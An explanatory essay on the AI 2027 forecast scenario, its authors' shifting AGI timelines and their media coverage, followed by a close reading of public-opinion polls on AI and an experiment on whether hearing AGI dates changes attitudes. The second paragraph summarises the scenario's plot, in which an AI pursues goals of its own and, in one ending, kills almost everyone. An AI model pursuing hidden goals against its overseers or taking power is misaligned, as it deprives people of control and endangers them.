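Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, after more than a dozen role-playing exercises with hundreds of people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, was already known as a forecaster for a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote AI 2027 to make it more readable, reviews the earlier post in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The 2021 post predicted the years after ChatGPT's release surprisingly well, though it also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that Alexander says did not happen. Alexander was reviewing a colleague's work, but readers can check the post themselves.

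In AI 2027, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research. AI passes human level around the middle of the year and is far beyond it by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and the race between the two countries tightens. When signs appear that the AI is pursuing goals of its own, a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. The story then has two endings. In one, the race continues, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and keeps its AI under control, with a good deal of luck.

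The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing in 2024. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and Eli Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year (the mode), and because moving the whole plot to a later year would have been a lot of work.

A forecaster's mode can be well before the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, with the other 40% spread thinly over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. Alexander suggested reading AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of things going that fast or faster.

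The details were even less likely, because, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, each detail added to a story is another chance to be wrong. Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve this. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of three years without anything extraordinary is only 0.97<sup>36</sup>, or about 33%. A realistic story therefore needs some unlikely events, even though the particular ones chosen will probably not occur.

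A story also reaches people whom a probability distribution wouldn't. Lifland says the team chose the form partly because it makes the future feel "more pressing or real", and the response was much bigger than they had expected. The story also led many readers to focus on the exact year, more than the team had anticipated, and Lifland thinks the title contributed.

### The "delay" of January 2026

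Progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario, and in December the group's AI Futures Model gave later dates. News outlets reported a postponement. Inc's headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He’s Changing His Timeline", which was wrong about the original date, since humanity survives 2027 in both of the scenario's endings. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) introduced Kokotajlo as a "Leading AI Doomsayer".

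Later that month, AI Futures Project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It says that several articles implied the group had been confident about 2027, which it never was. It also says that some articles exaggerated the change in forecasts by comparing the date Kokotajlo had previously considered most likely with the new model's output, which was calculated differently. Journalists also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although they were based on Lifland's settings. The website said whose settings they were, but the group made Kokotajlo's the default to prevent further confusion. The group also wrote to the publications. Only one replied, and it denied that its article was wrong.

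Comparing like with like gives a smaller change. These are the two forecasters' medians for AGI or something close to it:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

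Since publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Comparing the scenario's date for superintelligence, early 2028, with the new model's representative date of July 2034 would instead have given a delay of more than six years. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had become later, but they missed how small the change was compared with earlier ones. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median had moved 29 years earlier.

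Some headlines also described AGI as if its arrival were scheduled. A revised date shows that a forecaster has changed their mind, not necessarily that anything has happened to AI itself. No one had "bought humanity time" in January 2026, because no one had slowed AI development.

News reports can confuse the milestone being forecast as easily as they can omit the uncertainty. In April 2026, Observer reported that the authors now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. Those years match the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland had given the previous December for an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's programmers but not its researchers or other staff. Their medians for AGI at the start of 2026 were 2030 and 2035. Observer also described the scenario inconsistently, first saying that AGI by 2027 was "plausible" and a few paragraphs later calling it a "prophesied AGI moment".

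### The return to 2027

By the time Observer's article appeared, the forecasts were moving earlier again. AI Futures Project opened its April update with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In November, Lifland and colleagues returned to a forecast of 2027 because of METR's findings at Anthropic. They calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the one in AI 2027, a scenario that had looked too fast in January.

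This time the authors did some of the simplifying themselves by titling the post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title omits both the milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the assumption of no deliberate slowdown, although the same post calls for such a slowdown.

The authors also want to change what people do, which gives them a reason to publicise an early date, just as company leaders have a reason to promise one. It counts in their favour that in 2025 they were willing to publish later dates. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November update but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline "rather than a possibility", and advises them to prepare also for it not arriving by then.

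AI 2027 can be checked at the end of 2027, but the November forecast may never get a proper test because it assumes that neither companies nor governments slow AI down. If either does so during 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong, though anyone who remembers only the title will count it as another missed date.

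## What it means for people to welcome AI

Whether companies or governments slow AI down depends partly on whether the public welcomes it. Welcoming AI can mean feeling excited about it, judging that it will do more good than harm, using it, trusting the companies that make it, or wanting it to develop quickly. People also differ in how much they care about AI compared with other issues, which is called its salience. A person's answer about one of these is often a poor guide to their answers about the others.

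### One person, six answers

Dana, a hypothetical bookkeeper, uses a chatbot most working days because it saves her an hour. She is more worried than excited about the spread of AI. She expects it to be good for her own work but bad for society, because she thinks there will be fewer jobs for people starting out. She doesn't trust the heads of AI companies and would like them to slow down, unless that would put China ahead. When she votes, she thinks about rent and health insurance.

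Dana can use AI and worry about it without contradicting herself. A pollster who asked only about use would count her as having accepted AI, while one who asked only about feelings would count her as worried. Even with both results, a politician wouldn't know whether AI could change her vote.

The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* quotes real people with similarly mixed views. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, regularly uses AI to create assignments, but is deeply concerned about its effects on children and wants the government to regulate it. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, thinks AI is wonderful for some purposes and fears it will make people lazy, but says the speed of its development "doesn't really bother me". Both see uses for AI and worry about it, but they disagree about whether anything needs to change.

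### Feelings and expected benefits

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has the longest-running measure of feelings about AI. Since 2021 it has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports the latest answers, from 3,488 American adults in June 2026. The last column of the table shows how many people used ChatGPT, from Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

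| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

Almost all of the rise in concern about AI came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared. Since then, concern has hardly changed, while the share of adults using ChatGPT has more than doubled. Pew changed its ChatGPT question in 2026, so the latest measured increase in use may be somewhat too large or too small. Evidently, people have tried AI despite the public's concern, and wider use hasn't reduced that concern.

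The overall share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has been flat since 2023, but the trend differs by age. The share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Adults under 30 were the least worried age group in 2023 and are now more worried than those aged 50 to 64.

Pew's question is about AI in daily life, which for most people probably means chatbots, search results and automated customer service. The forecasts discussed so far are about systems that could replace researchers or most office workers. A person could be relaxed about chatbots but appalled by systems that replace workers, or annoyed by chatbots but hopeful about an AI that cures diseases. So the 52% doesn't measure the share of Americans who don't want AGI.

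People answer differently when asked about benefits. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 23% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one. Like Dana, some people seem to think AI will be better for them than for everybody else.

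Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 53% of Americans believe AI will do more harm than good in their everyday lives, while 34% believe the opposite. In Pew's survey, 31% gave a negative answer about their own lives, but Pew also let people answer "equally positive and negative", and 27% did. Quinnipiac reported no such middle answer. The middle option probably accounts for most of the difference between the two negative figures, because among people who took a side, 57% were negative in Pew's survey (31 out of 54) and 61% in Quinnipiac's (53 out of 87).

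People are more hopeful when the question is about science. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% that it would make life worse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans are optimistic about scientific advances but concerned about jobs. These results suggest that, given the choice, many people would welcome some of what advanced AI might do and reject the rest.

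### Use and trust

Use is the easiest part of acceptance to measure. In Pew's February survey, 49% of adults said they used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% said they used them every day. The 2024 figure isn't strictly comparable, because Pew asked then whether people had ever used a chatbot, and asked only people who had heard of them. But the change in wording is unlikely to explain a 16-point rise, especially since ChatGPT use was already rising quickly under the old wording.

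AI use can be very weak evidence of what people want. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear whether or not anyone asks for them. And 38% of employed adults use chatbots at work, some of whom may have managers who expect it. Still, three in ten adults, or about three in five chatbot users, say chatbots help their productivity.

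People's trust in the makers of AI is low however pollsters ask about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 45% had none. The poll had 1,202 participants, according to Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024. In Pew's survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024, but distrust rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans.

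Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, concluded that the industry "needs to give people a reason to welcome AI". About half of adults already use chatbots, and most of those users say they get more done, yet concern is as high as it was in 2023. People who already find AI useful may need a different reason to welcome it, such as evidence that companies will be careful or share the gains.

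Trust is low in government as well as in companies. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, the most popular choice to oversee AI was the tech industry itself (28%), followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). Some people who distrust the industry may have chosen it because they trust politicians even less.

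### The pace people want

Recent polls have asked about the pace of AI in different ways. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. IRTAFAX (2026), a Ukrainian news outlet, describes a poll that Public First conducted for Politico, which surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the full results of Quinnipiac's question.

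| Poll | Answers offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 (Labow) | Too fast / about right / too slow | 64% / 27% / 8% |
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 (Gottfried and colleagues) | Too quickly / right pace / too slowly / not sure | 63% / 19% / 2% / 16% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until experts can evaluate safety / slow down to do so / keep the current pace / speed up | 30% / 47% / 14% / 5% |
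| Public First, 13–15 September 2026 (IRTAFAX) | Pause / continue towards more powerful AI | 45–51% / 31–40%, depending on the country |
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | Develop AI carefully / develop it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% / about 20% |

In polls seven months apart, AP-NORC and Pew found almost the same share of people answering "too fast". Their other figures differ, probably because Pew counted people who weren't sure separately. In AP-NORC's poll, such people seem to have mostly chosen "about right" or "too slow". If so, the 8% who chose "too slow" may include quite a few people with no real opinion.

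People who say AI is developing "too fast" may mean different things. In March 2026, a slight majority told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected, and some people may call it too fast mainly because it surprised them. Others may mean that they or the law can't keep up. Only some of these people want anyone to slow AI down.

When Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, 77% chose stopping or slowing down. That is more than the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. The most likely reason is that Quinnipiac's options mentioned evaluating safety. Someone comfortable with the pace might still agree to slow down if a safety check required it.

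Quinnipiac's results also show why the six-country figures should be read carefully. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% of Americans wanted to stop. Public First offered only two, and between 45% and 51% of people in every country, including the United States, chose a pause. Anyone who wanted AI to continue more slowly had to pick one of the two, so both groups probably include people who wanted a slowdown.

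A CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 Americans on 16–18 September 2026 found that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. These wishes are compatible if the United States is far enough ahead to slow down, or if China slows down too. Otherwise people have to choose between them, and most polls that require a choice find a preference for caution. El Balad reports that 81% in the Quinnipiac poll put safety ahead of leading the innovation race, although 69% also thought it important to keep competing with China.

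Donald Trump's voters are more divided. In the six-country poll, 44% of them supported a pause and 40% wanted development to continue. Nearly half thought the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. A majority for slowing down could therefore shrink considerably in a real debate, once opponents brought up China. It could also grow if China agreed to slow down too, since that would remove the main argument against slowing down.

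Just Capital, a non-profit organisation that studies how companies treat the public, found that 78% of Americans who use AI every day support pausing or slowing its development so that people can evaluate each new model more carefully, a higher share than among people who use it less. Daily users may have seen more of AI's mistakes, or have a better idea of how fast it is improving. Whatever the reason, a company can't assume that its most frequent users want the next model as soon as possible.

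### Attitudes in other countries

Americans are more negative about AI than people in many other places. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* finds that people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia are consistently more likely to be negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 65% of Spaniards use a chatbot every week, compared with 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons.

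People who aren't hostile to AI don't necessarily welcome it. According to Social Europe, between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, Poland, France, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. They could still come to welcome AI or oppose it. Some may already be shifting, since about half of respondents in France, Germany and Spain preferred a pause in the six-country poll. But that poll asked about more powerful AI, while YouGov asked about AI in general.

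Opinion on the benefits of AI has improved in several countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on surveys by the polling company Ipsos in 30 countries. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought the benefits of AI products outweighed the drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Great Britain. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 12 points in Pew's surveys. The two questions measure different things, and a person can become both more worried about AI and more impressed by it, so some of this contrast may come from the questions rather than the countries.

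Comparisons with poorer countries depend on how pollsters reach people. Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries, including India and Brazil, on behalf of Google. An online survey misses people without internet access, who are unlikely to use AI. For Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), interviewers spoke to people in person in India, Brazil, Indonesia and several other countries, and by phone in Japan and South Korea. Great enthusiasm in an online poll of India may reflect the views of Indians who are already online.

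### Why experts expect more benefit than the public

Experts are more optimistic than the public. In 2025, Pew Research Center reported that 56% of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. In 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel found a smaller gap on benefits, with 57.5% for experts and 42% for the public. The expert figures are close but the public figures differ by 25 points, so the results probably depend a lot on how each project questioned the public.

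Gender accounts for only six or seven points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public in Pew's survey. Men tend to be more positive about AI, and most of the experts were men. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive impact, so about three-quarters must have been men for the overall figure to be 56%. If half had been women, it would have been about 50%. The public figure already reflects a roughly equal mix of men and women, of whom 22% and 12% respectively expected a positive impact.

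Money doesn't explain much of the experts' optimism either. Among experts at private companies, 63% expected a positive impact, but so did 55% of those at universities, who generally have less to gain from AI sales. University researchers may have grants, reputations and former students that depend on AI, but if financial interest explained the optimism, we would expect a bigger difference between the two groups.

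People who think AI will be good for the world are presumably more likely to make a career of it, and those who change their minds may leave. This would make experts optimistic even if expertise had no effect on anyone's opinion. Pew's data don't rule this out, but we would also expect it to make experts more positive than the public about everything, and they aren't. Only 11% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on elections, compared with 9% of the public, and 61% expected it to do harm, compared with 50% of the public.

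Experts and the public differ most on work. Pew found that 73% of experts, but only 23% of the public, expected AI to improve how people do their jobs. Three-quarters of experts thought AI was very likely to make people more productive, compared with 17% of the public. Job losses were expected by 64% of the public and 39% of experts, and by June 2026 the public's figure had risen to 71%. The two groups disagree about what will happen as well as whether it will be good, so events will settle some of the disagreement. If AI makes workers much more productive without reducing employment, the public may come to share the experts' view. If it raises productivity by reducing employment, both groups will have been partly right, and the public will have little reason to be pleased.

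Many people seem to expect powerful AI without expecting much good from it, so doubts about its power don't seem to explain why the public expects fewer benefits than experts do. Four in ten adults thought AI would be able to think for itself within 20 years, while about half of the experts thought this was unlikely. Thirty-five percent of the public expected AI to cause major harm to humans, compared with 20% of the experts.

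### How the wording produces answers

People often answer survey questions about AI without having thought about them before, so small changes in wording can have large effects. A poll for Yahoo by YouGov (2025), which interviewed 1,770 American adults in October 2025, is a striking example. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) lists the share who thought each of these outcomes somewhat or very likely:

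- AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence (61%).
- AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can (64%).
- AI will become so advanced that it helps solve problems such as cancer and climate change (60%).
- AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it (63%).
- AI will destroy humanity (53%).

Since 61% and 64% add up to 125%, at least 25% of respondents must have called both of the first two outcomes likely. Both could come true if AI matched people at everything and then went no further. At least 24% called both the first and fourth outcomes likely. Those are harder to reconcile, because an AI that never surpasses human intelligence would probably not be too intellectually advanced for humans to control.

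Some of these people were probably showing what survey researchers call *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree with whatever statement an interviewer presents. Others may have been uncertain. Someone who gives AI a 50% chance of surpassing human intelligence might call it "somewhat likely" that it will and "somewhat likely" that it won't. A forecaster's probabilities for opposite outcomes must add up to 100%, but people's answers in this kind of poll don't have to. The same people could therefore be behind a headline that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity and another that most Americans expect AI never to outsmart us.

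Pollsters can reduce this problem by making people choose between the statements, but some statements that look like opposites can both be true. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 69.5% agreed that AI in science would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% that it would have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both, and they were very likely right, so forcing them to choose would have hidden a sensible opinion.

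Poll questions that give arguments tend to get different answers from those that don't. AI Impacts compares several older American polls, any of which could be quoted as showing the level of support for slowing AI. When Public First asked whether to accelerate AI, slow it down or continue at about the same pace, 33% chose to slow it. When Data for Progress read people one message for slowing AI and one against, 56% agreed with the message for slowing. Ipsos asked which was the bigger risk, and 75% chose "unchecked development" over regulation that slows AI down.

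Mentioning important people can have a similar effect. When YouGov asked about a six-month pause in 2023, it told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for one and feared "profound risks to society and humanity". Respondents who had never heard of the proposal learned that many experts supported it, but weren't told that many others opposed it. YouGov saw the problem and later tested three versions of the question.

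Poll results also depend on how strong the wording is. Gallup found in 2025 that 79% of Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll, slightly under half said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to prioritise competing with China. Support may have fallen between the two polls, but many people probably think leading in AI is important without thinking it is *very* important.

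### Polls with sponsors

Many AI polls come from organisations that want a particular result. Google paid for the 21-country Ipsos survey. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI, commissioned *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. The AI Policy Institute (2026), which also favours stricter rules, regularly publishes its own polls.

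A sponsor can influence a poll without falsifying anything, by choosing what to ask and which results to publish. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey includes a question about letting government experts test AI models before release. Before answering, respondents learn that the tests would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks, and then read what supporters think. This is a reasonable way to find out how people react after hearing about a policy, but a poor way to find out how many already wanted it, since some respondents had probably never heard of it before the survey.

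The margin of error doesn't cover any of this, because it reflects only the chance that a random sample differs from the population. Pollsters also calculate it in different ways. The Future of Life Institute's survey gives ±2.2 percentage points for 2,000 people, which is the figure for a simple random sample (about 0.98 / √2,000). AP-NORC gives ±2.9 for a slightly larger sample, and the Yahoo poll gives ±3.1 for a slightly smaller one. *Weighting*, or counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample matches the population, normally makes the margin larger. The institute's pollster also weighted its sample, so its margin is probably too small.

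Poll results are more reliable when they hold up across pollsters with different interests. For example, Pew and AP-NORC, which have no obvious stake in the answer, found that nearly the same share of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Low trust in AI companies also holds up across pollsters. The share who want to stop AI development outright is much less certain, because it depends heavily on which other options the poll offers.

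### How much AI matters to voters

Strong opinions have little political effect if people don't act on them. In early 2026 AI still ranked low among American voters' priorities.

When Fox News asked registered voters directly in June 2026, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent. But people can call any number of issues urgent. A voter who says the same about prices, health care, immigration and crime may not consider AI at all when choosing a candidate. Asking voters to rank the issues, or to name the most important one without a list, is a better test of how much AI matters to them.

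AI has probably gained public attention since the spring. In September, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and warnings from company leaders made the news. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69% of respondents had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. Data centres, already an issue in the primaries, were prominent in major midterm races by October, according to the Los Angeles Times. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes concern as increasing fast in September.

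People who follow a story in the news won't necessarily vote on it. The arguments over data centres are also partly about noise and local disruption, which neighbours would object to whatever the computers were used for. People who vote against a data centre in their town may have no view on AGI, although their votes could still slightly slow its development.

Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party could do a good job. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on the issue. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) say AI is developing too fast. A party that took a clear position could win votes from people who are worried about AI, which would give its opponents a reason to talk about AI too.

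## When the public expects advanced AI, and whether hearing a date changes minds

Telling voters how soon advanced AI could arrive might make them care more about AI. This would work only if voters expect it later than the person telling them does and if a nearer date would worry them more, and neither is obviously true.

### The public's own dates

In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans when machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their results published by the research organisation GovAI, gives median answers of a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using the same method as the 2016 survey of AI researchers, they got a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

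The computer scientist Toby Walsh found a smaller gap in the same direction at about that time. The median date was 2061 among his experts and 2039 among the non-experts, who were readers of a news article about AI.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the non-experts look less naive now. By December 2024, AI researchers had moved their date to 2042, close to that of Walsh's readers. Near the end of 2026, machines still do most physical work worse than people, so the milestone in the 2018 survey hasn't arrived, though missing a single 50% date doesn't make a forecast a failure.

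Americans gave even shorter timelines after ChatGPT appeared. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, in which 1,099 adults were asked these questions between May and July 2023. Among those who did not answer "never", the median estimate was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

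That order is hard to make sense of. On most definitions, AGI is at least as capable as human-level AI, and superintelligence is far more capable than either. The survey defined "robots/AIs" and "large language models" but not these three terms, so many people probably guessed their meanings from how they sounded.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) found much more doubt in Sweden. The researchers invited a random sample of adults to take part between June and October 2024, and about a quarter (1,026 people) did. Of those who answered the question, 71.6% thought AI would never lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and about 13% expected such machines within ten years.

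More Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than machines that could do every job (28.4%). Both beliefs could be right, since an AI might escape human control while still being bad at some jobs, such as cutting hair.

| Survey | Milestone | How people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, US, 2018 | Better than the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks | A probability for each of three years | 54% by 2028 |
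| AIMS, US, 2023 | AGI, with no definition | A number of years, "already" or "never" | Median of two years, without the "never" answers |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | All types of jobs as well as humans | "Will" or "will not", then a range of years | 71.6% never |

### Why the surveys disagree

The form of the answer could account for a lot of the difference between the American and Swedish results. Someone who gives a milestone a 40% chance would presumably tell the Swedish researchers that it won't happen, and they would record the answer as "never". Suppose seven people in ten give the milestone a 40% chance and the other three give it 80%. In a yes-or-no survey, 70% of them would say "never", about the same as in Sweden. But their average probability would be

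0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52%,

which is close to the American figure for 2028. The same opinions could therefore produce either headline.

People also tend to say "50%" when they have no idea. If many of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents did this when asked about the next ten years, the combined date would be early even though few of them had any real expectation about 2028.

The AIMS survey shows how much the number of "never" answers depends on wording. When Anthis and colleagues asked how many years it would take for AI to be sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences, 10% said it would never happen. When they asked whether AI could *ever* be sentient, and offered "not sure" as an answer, 23.8% said no. So at least roughly 14% of participants must have said AI could never be sentient, yet answered the other question with a date or said it had already happened. The wording "If you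 had to guess, how many years from now" seems to have led people to give dates for something they didn't think was possible.

Definitions matter too, because the researchers in 2016 were forecasting HLMI, a harder milestone that covers every task. Zhang and Dafoe thought the gap between the public and experts was too large for this to explain, and pointed to a 2017 pilot survey that they said had used the researchers' definition and still produced early dates. But the definition they quote from the pilot asks only for "the intelligence of an average human being", which is much easier to reach, so the pilot doesn't show what the public would have said about HLMI.

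Müller and Bostrom's survey of experts is a better comparison because its milestone was similar to Zhang and Dafoe's. Those experts typically gave a date between 2040 and 2050. An easier definition might therefore explain a decade or two of the gap, but the public would still expect advanced AI well before the experts do.

Members of the public who knew more about computers gave only modestly different forecasts. In GovAI's survey, people with a computer science or engineering degree gave a median 50% chance of advanced AI by 2028, compared with 54% for all respondents, and both groups gave 70% for 2038. Those with the degrees were clearly more doubtful only about 2068 (73% against 88%). Fors Connolly and colleagues expected knowledge to affect people's dates more than their views on whether something would happen at all. But among Swedes who expected machines to be able to do every job,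 self-rated knowledge of AI had almost no relationship with the date they gave.

Even when the public gives a date, it isn't always earlier than the experts'. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the public's date for eight-hour software tasks was seven years later than the experts'. Perhaps people give early dates for something vague and impressive like "AGI", and later ones when they picture a machine doing a particular day's work. The Swedish question also asked about *all* jobs, and as Fors Connolly and colleagues point out, AI researchers give much later dates for all occupations than for all tasks.

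Members of the public disagree about when AGI will arrive. Many Americans in 2023 would already have agreed with a campaigner who said it was three years away, while many Swedes in 2024 thought it would never happen.

### Expecting AI soon and worrying about it

There is only weak evidence that people who give early dates for advanced AI are more worried about it than people who give late ones. They would be more worried if fear made people expect AI soon, or if expecting it soon made them afraid.

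In Sweden, people who expected mass unemployment sooner also tended to expect a big improvement in living standards sooner. Among people who expected both, the correlation was 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This suggests that they differed more in how fast they thought AI would change things in general than in how frightened they were. Older people tended to give earlier dates for uncontrollable superintelligence, yet they were, if anything, more likely to be optimistic about AI overall.

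Concern about AI is more closely connected with whether people think it will change much than with when they expect it to arrive. Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers. Optimists (47%) mostly expected benefits, ambivalent people (42%) expected medical breakthroughs along with serious harm, and sceptics (11%) expected little benefit or harm. Only about 8% of the sceptics expected mass unemployment, compared with 70% of the ambivalent group.

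Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025), in *World-making for a future with sentient AI*, studied what predicts people's forecasts about sentient AI. Political orientation, seeing minds in AI and treating it as human-like were related to every forecast they studied. They also tested support for AI policies, but it wasn't related to every forecast.

People can also expect disruption from AI soon and still be glad of it now. In a survey from the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 40% of respondents expected AI to automate their own jobs within a decade, and 72% said it had noticeably improved their daily lives. Many respondents gave both answers. More than half of the sample used AI every day, so the survey is weak evidence about people who avoid it.

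None of these surveys can show what would happen if people changed their minds about the date. That takes an experiment.

### Menon and Zhang's experiment

In March 2024, Zhang and another political scientist, Anil Menon, ran a survey experiment on 2,440 American adults. They tested whether hearing that advanced AI was coming soon would make people more worried about AI or more willing to support policies to deal with it.

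*Construal level theory*, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, gave good reason to expect that hearing an earlier date would change people's minds. It holds that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. Someone moving house next year might think about "a fresh start", while someone moving tomorrow thinks about boxes and where to park the van. If the theory applies to AI, people should think of job losses in 2060 as a general trend, but picture specific consequences of job losses in 2026, such as a missed rent payment. The nearer date should therefore cause more worry, and perhaps more demand for government action.

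Menon and Zhang randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Depending on the group, the text said this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group received no date.

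Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), job retraining, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

According to the abstract reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reading a nearer date generally didn't make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that had read a date were, taken together, more concerned about technological unemployment than the group that hadn't, but no more supportive of the policies.

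UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people who had read about AI's rapid development expected automation somewhat sooner, but Menon and Zhang considered the change too small to be meaningful. The article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. That is hard to reconcile with its later statement, which the abstract supports, that participants who heard an imminent date weren't significantly more alarmed than those who heard a distant one.

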